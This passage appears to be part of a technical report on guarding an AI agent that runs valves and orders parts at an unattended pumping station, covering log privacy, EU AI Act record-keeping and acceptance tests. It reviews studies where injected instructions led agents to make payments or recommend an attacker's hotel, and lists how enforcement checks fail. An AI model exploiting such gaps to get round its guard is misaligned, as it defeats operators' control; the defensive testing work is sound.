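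With a hash chain, deleting a field after the guard has calculated the record's digest makes the record look altered. The `erased` list explains the change but can't prove that nobody changed anything else. The guard can avoid this by putting only a digest of the name in the record from the start, as Kodathala does with personal data:

```json
"approved_by": "sha256:5d0c...",
"approver_key": "key-7"
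```

The first value is a digest of the technician's name and a long random number, called a salt. Without the salt, anyone with a list of 20 employees could calculate 20 digests and see which one matches. The guard keeps the name and the salt in a separate file. An auditor entitled to see the name receives both and can check them against the record. The operators can erase the name later by deleting every copy of the name and the salt.

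Each record should have a new salt, so that nobody can link a technician's records by comparing digests. But headquarters needs to link some records so that the replay can find approvals by a dismissed technician. It can do this using the second value, a stable identifier for the technician's key, because the revocation refers to the same key. The identifier remains personal data as long as someone can connect it with the technician, so the operators should restrict access to the list that matches identifiers to technicians.

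Styra lets an operator mask each output differently, so the complete record can stay on site while headquarters receives a masked copy. But an unattended pumping station is a bad place to keep the only complete copy. The guard could instead encrypt the names and salts with an auditor's public key and upload them with the log.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires systems that it classifies as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Springlex, *Article 12 Record-keeping*, 2024). The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation.

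Two other articles set the retention period. Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider, the organisation that develops or markets the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26, reproduced by Springlex (2024), sets the same minimum for a deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The period may have to be longer to suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it.

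These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them without changing the three articles. Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets these dates:

| System | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
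| Products, or safety components of products, under the laws in Section A of Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| The same, but intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. It also lists critical infrastructure, which includes safety components in the water supply, among the uses in Annex III. Under the amended definition, a component counts if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, but not if it is used solely for efficiency or convenience.

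An agent that moves valves in a public water supply could therefore be high-risk, while one that only writes reports and orders parts probably isn't. The relief valve and the ordinary control code might also affect the classification, because they limit the harm a faulty agent can do. The operators should get legal advice well before December 2027.

Different rules apply if the agent is part of a machine, such as a pump sold with built-in AI. The amending regulation moves machinery out of the main group of products, so the AI Act's logging articles won't apply to it directly. According to the Council, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions to carry over include the provider's duty to keep logs but not the deployer's.

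At the station's rate, six months of records come to about 364,000, or 364 MB, so the operators do not need to delete them early to save space. None of the three articles requires a hash chain, but an operator whose buffer had discarded nine days of decisions would struggle to show that the system had recorded its events over its lifetime. The operators should keep gap markers, and an explanation of each loss, for as long as they keep the surrounding records.

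## Testing the enforcement before relying on it

An audit after an outage can find a wrong decision, but by then the valve has moved. The operators need evidence beforehand that the guard stops forbidden calls and lets useful ones through. Published studies show how similar checks have performed for other agents, but tests at the station have to show whether this guard works there.

### What blocking bad calls has achieved

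Much of the evidence comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state. Blocking some of the agent's calls can raise that score. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, traced the effect to tools that carry out any well-formed call, so an agent that wrongly cancels a non-refundable booking gets no error message. Silent failures of this kind made up 78 percent of the failures they observed. When a check blocks the cancellation, the database stays intact and the agent gets a reason and another chance.

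Three groups ran the same tasks with and without such checks:

| Study | Agent's model | Tasks | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Average of three larger models | Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Average of three larger models | Retail | 86.3% | 87.4% |
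| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Retail | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The result in the first row is the best supported. Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random seeds and got 30.8 and 43.1 percent. On the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent, while the change on the other 24 could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues' differences in the table could also be due to chance, but the share of airline tasks their agent completed in all three attempts rose from 23 to 37 percent, a statistically significant increase.

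Checks add little where the tools already refuse forbidden calls. In Reddy and colleagues' tests on eight retail tasks with such tools, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37 when checks were added, largely because a faulty check blocked corrected retries. At the station, the valve controller already refuses openings above 60 percent, but the supplier accepts any order it receives, so the guard matters more for the budget than for the valve limit.

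A completed task can still contain a violation. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 retail runs in which an agent without enforcement looked up products before verifying the customer, and 13 of them got full marks. Yu and colleagues therefore counted violations separately from task completion, using hand-written rules instead of the ones their gate enforced. The share of data-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent in the retail tasks and from 66 to under 3 percent in the airline tasks. With the gate, the airline agent also made only a third as many changes, which partly explains why it broke fewer rules.

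Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, FORGE, also worked on a team of agents that needed a supervisor's approval to read a drug-label database. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 runs. With enforcement, they made 40 again, and FORGE blocked them all. All 15 answers were correct both with and without enforcement. On the AgentDojo attacks, FORGE cut the success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but the same policy lowered completion of ordinary tasks from 84 to 63 percent.

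### What a perfect score is worth

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested a set of logical rules, a hand-written scoring program and a language model on the same 20 cases, and all three scored 20 out of 20. They say that the cases are few and that they designed them together with the rules, so the result mainly shows that each version follows its specification. Their tests of weakened versions are more informative. The scoring program wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step cases when it lacked its rules about combinations of calls, and the language model's accuracy fell to 75 percent when its prompt lacked explicit rules.

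Yuan and colleagues' gateway blocked all 48 attacks in a suite they had assembled from published techniques. It raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent), all of them database queries containing "OR". The researchers warn that it may miss new kinds of attack.

A check that fails on 14 percent of cases would score 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. A check that fails on 6 percent would score 48 out of 48 about as often. To rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 3,000 cases without an error. These figures assume that the test cases are a random sample of future calls, which hand-picked cases are not. For example, Reddy and colleagues measured a gain of 12 percentage points on all 50 airline tasks, but 30 points on eight tasks chosen because the target failure was common in them.

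It also matters who wrote the rules and the tests:

| Study | Who wrote the rules | Who wrote the test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | The researchers, from the benchmark's policy | τ²-bench |
| Palumbo and colleagues | The researchers, partly from the benchmark's policy | Public benchmarks and the researchers |
| Yu and colleagues | Their compiler, from τ²-bench's policy and their own AgentDojo policies | Public benchmarks, plus one attack by the researchers |
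| Ravindran and Deochake | The researchers | The researchers |
| Yuan and colleagues | The researchers | The researchers |
| *Before the Tool Call* | The company that develops the system | Attackers competing for a bounty |

The bounty test in *Before the Tool Call* is harder to tune a system for because the attackers chose their own methods. With $5,000 on offer, they got the model to take a forbidden action in 74.6 percent of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. But a policy that denied everything would also score zero, so a low attack success rate means little without a measure of how much useful work the agent can still do.

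*Sapien* uses a stricter test, which assumes that the attacker controls the agent completely and checks whether the policy would permit any sequence of calls that achieves the attack. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether the attack fools the model. *Sapien*'s policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of the attacks on AgentDojo, but only 62 to 85 percent on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. At the station, a completely hijacked agent could spend the whole 1,000-euro share of the budget on the first day by buying genuine parts that nobody needs.

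None of these studies set out to test an outage. Yu and colleagues came closest to the station's conditions, because they ran their main model on their own premises and their gate decides in microseconds without using a model. But they compared an agent with and without the gate and did not vary the network connection. Cherifi's charging stations store more than 25,000 accepted identifiers for offline use, but the published success rate measures repairs rather than authorization. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked offline, but they tested update packages instead of tool calls.

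### Failures that remain

An agent can use a permitted action for a bad purpose. Yu and colleagues' banking rule allows payments only to people the customer has named or already dealt with. It blocked every attempted payment to an attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent made the injected payment to someone the customer had already dealt with. With a second model this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments came to $41,250. The station could require every order to name a repair that the operators have assigned. If the agent named a real repair but ordered the wrong part, the budget share and the daily limit would still cap the loss.

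Some attacks don't need a forbidden call. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, several of the remaining attacks got the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel in its reply. *Sapien* also can't help if an injection persuades the agent to stop working. The station's agent makes about 83 calls an hour, so the guard could raise an alarm after an hour without one. During an outage, only someone on site would see the alarm.

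Enforcement also has no effect on a rule that nobody encoded. Both τ²-bench policies tell the agent to make one tool call at a time, but Palumbo and colleagues' rules left this out. The airline agents broke this instruction in 34.5 percent of their tool-calling turns without FORGE and 34.0 percent with it. Of the 40 violations that got past Yu and colleagues' retail gate, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had missed. Similarly, R2 in the station's policy limits how far a valve opens but not how often it moves, so the agent could wear out valve 2 by opening and closing it all day.

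False denials can cost more than attacks do. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with a correct solution to the task. Their cancellation check was right all 161 times, but their baggage check was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. In Yu and colleagues' tests without attacks, the cost varied with the kind of work:

| AgentDojo tasks | Completed without the gate | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|
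| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team chat | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The gate allows most actions only on targets that the user has named. A chat assistant often has to open a link that a colleague posted, and the gate can't distinguish this from opening an attacker's link. The gate should block fewer legitimate actions by the station's agent, because the agent's valves and parts come from fixed lists.

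A correct denial can also keep an agent from finishing its task if it can't find another way. On one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' agent kept running into the same check and failed all five attempts.

### Preparing the acceptance tests

The testers should use the station's own computer and production settings, with the pumps isolated and a test account at the supplier. Someone who didn't write the rules should write the test cases. After each test, the testers should check the valve's position and the supplier's order list.

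Some tests need bundles and leases that expire within hours. The operators should sign these with a separate test key and remove that key from the station afterwards. If they used the normal key, an attacker could later present a test bundle as a genuine one.

The unit tests send requests straight to the engine, with values on both sides of every limit. For a policy with the original 60 percent limit, they would include:

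| Rule | Allow | Deny |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The station's agent reads a sensor | An unknown agent reads a sensor |
| R2 | Open a free valve to 60 percent | Open it to 61 percent |
| R3 | A price equal to the money left | One cent more |
| R4 | The lockout switch reads "free" | It reads "locked", or there is no reading |
| R5 | The third order of the day | The fourth |
| R6 | A 201-euro order, 23 hours after the last update | The same order after 24 hours |

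Each test case should satisfy all the other rules, so that only the rule under test can change the answer. The testers should then break the rules on purpose, for example by deleting R4 or changing `<=` to `<` in R2, and run the cases again. If every case still passes with a broken rule, the tests don't cover that rule. Ravindran and Deochake recommend such mutation tests, along with scenarios written by independent authors.

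The testers should also make the engine fail and find out whether calls still go through. Reddy and colleagues' checks let a call through if the check crashes, which is reasonable in an experiment but dangerous when the call operates a valve.

### Nine tests for the pumping station

The operators should accept the station only if it passes all nine:

| Test | Expected result | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
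| **Unit tests:** run the cases above | Every answer matches the table | No wrong answers, at least one failed case for each broken rule, and a denial whenever the engine fails |
| **Every tool:** send one permitted and one forbidden call through each tool | Four calls take effect and four don't | Eight matching log records, and no way for the agent's account to reach the motor or supplier directly |
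| **Pulled cable:** disconnect the station for 25 hours and replay a normal day's calls | The guard decides as it did online, except where a rule depends on the age of its information | No call waits for the network, and wrong denials stay below a limit set beforehand |
| **Offline restart:** cut the power 30 times with the cable still out | The guard loads its stored policy and continues | The bundle number, order count and budget are unchanged, and no action lacks a record |
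| **Full disk:** fill the shared space, then the guard's reserve | The guard keeps working at first, then denies every call | No action lacks a record, old entries survive, and work resumes once there is space |
| **Wrong clock:** set the clock back a year, then forward ten | The bundle's remaining life doesn't change | The agent gains no extra orders, and the log shows both changes |
| **Expired bundle:** let a one-hour bundle lapse offline | The fallback policy takes over | The guard allows readings, reports and a 30 percent opening, but denies 31 percent and all orders |
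| **Revocation during the outage:** dismiss a technician while the cable is out | The technician's access ends when the lease lapses or the revocation arrives | No request succeeds after that, and headquarters flags every request allowed after the dismissal |
| **Missing log entries:** upload one copy of the log without records 501 to 600 and another without the newest 50 | Headquarters detects both losses | It marks the exact gaps, and it acknowledges the first copy only up to record 500 |

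The testers should disconnect the network cable beyond the station's router as well as at the computer, because a missing local connection usually causes an immediate error, while a server that never answers can leave a program waiting. They should also review every denial in the replay. A limit of two wrong denials a day would be strict but realistic for four tools. At Yuan and colleagues' rate, there would be 24 a day.

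Testers should cut the power several times and restart the guard without a network connection. Some of the cuts should come while the guard is sending an order, since Zhou's tests of CATP did not include power cuts. The testers should then delete the policy file and restart the guard once more. Unlike CATP, the guard should then deny every call, as the specification in *Before the Tool Call* requires.

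In the full-disk test, the ordinary control code must keep the pressure in range while the guard is denying everything. The testers should also turn the emergency key to confirm that the guard can still record an override in the space reserved for overrides.

**Wrong clock.** Moving the clock forward may well expose a fault in R5. If the order count resets at midnight by the ordinary clock, the agent gets three more orders. The developers could instead allow three orders in any 24 hours of running time, which would also stop the agent from placing three orders just before midnight and three more just after.

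**Expired bundle.** Testers should next offer an older bundle with a later expiry date, and the updater must reject it. A newer valid bundle should then restore the normal rules.

**Revocation.** During the outage, the guard may still allow requests after headquarters revokes a permission, as long as the lease is running. Suppose headquarters dismisses the technician at 10:00 and the lease ends at noon. The guard should allow requests at 9:59 and 10:01 and deny one at 12:01. *VERA* (2026), a design for revoking agents' permissions, treats a permission as revoked from the time recorded in the revocation log, so under that definition headquarters should flag the 10:01 request but not the one at 9:59. The testers should repeat the test with a longer lease and reconnect the cable before the lease ends, to check that the guard applies the revocation before it sends any queued orders. They should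 also give the technician two separate delegations and check that the operators find and revoke both.

**Missing log entries.** For the second copy, headquarters also needs the checkpoint from the second device in the cabinet. The guard should then resend the missing records from its own log.

The operators should repeat the affected tests after any change to the rules, the guard or the tools. They should also replay a normal day again when they switch to a new model. Reddy and colleagues chose their checks using GPT-4o mini. When they applied the same checks to the stronger GPT-5.2, overall success rose from 61 to 72 percent, but results got worse on three tasks where the checks blocked calls.
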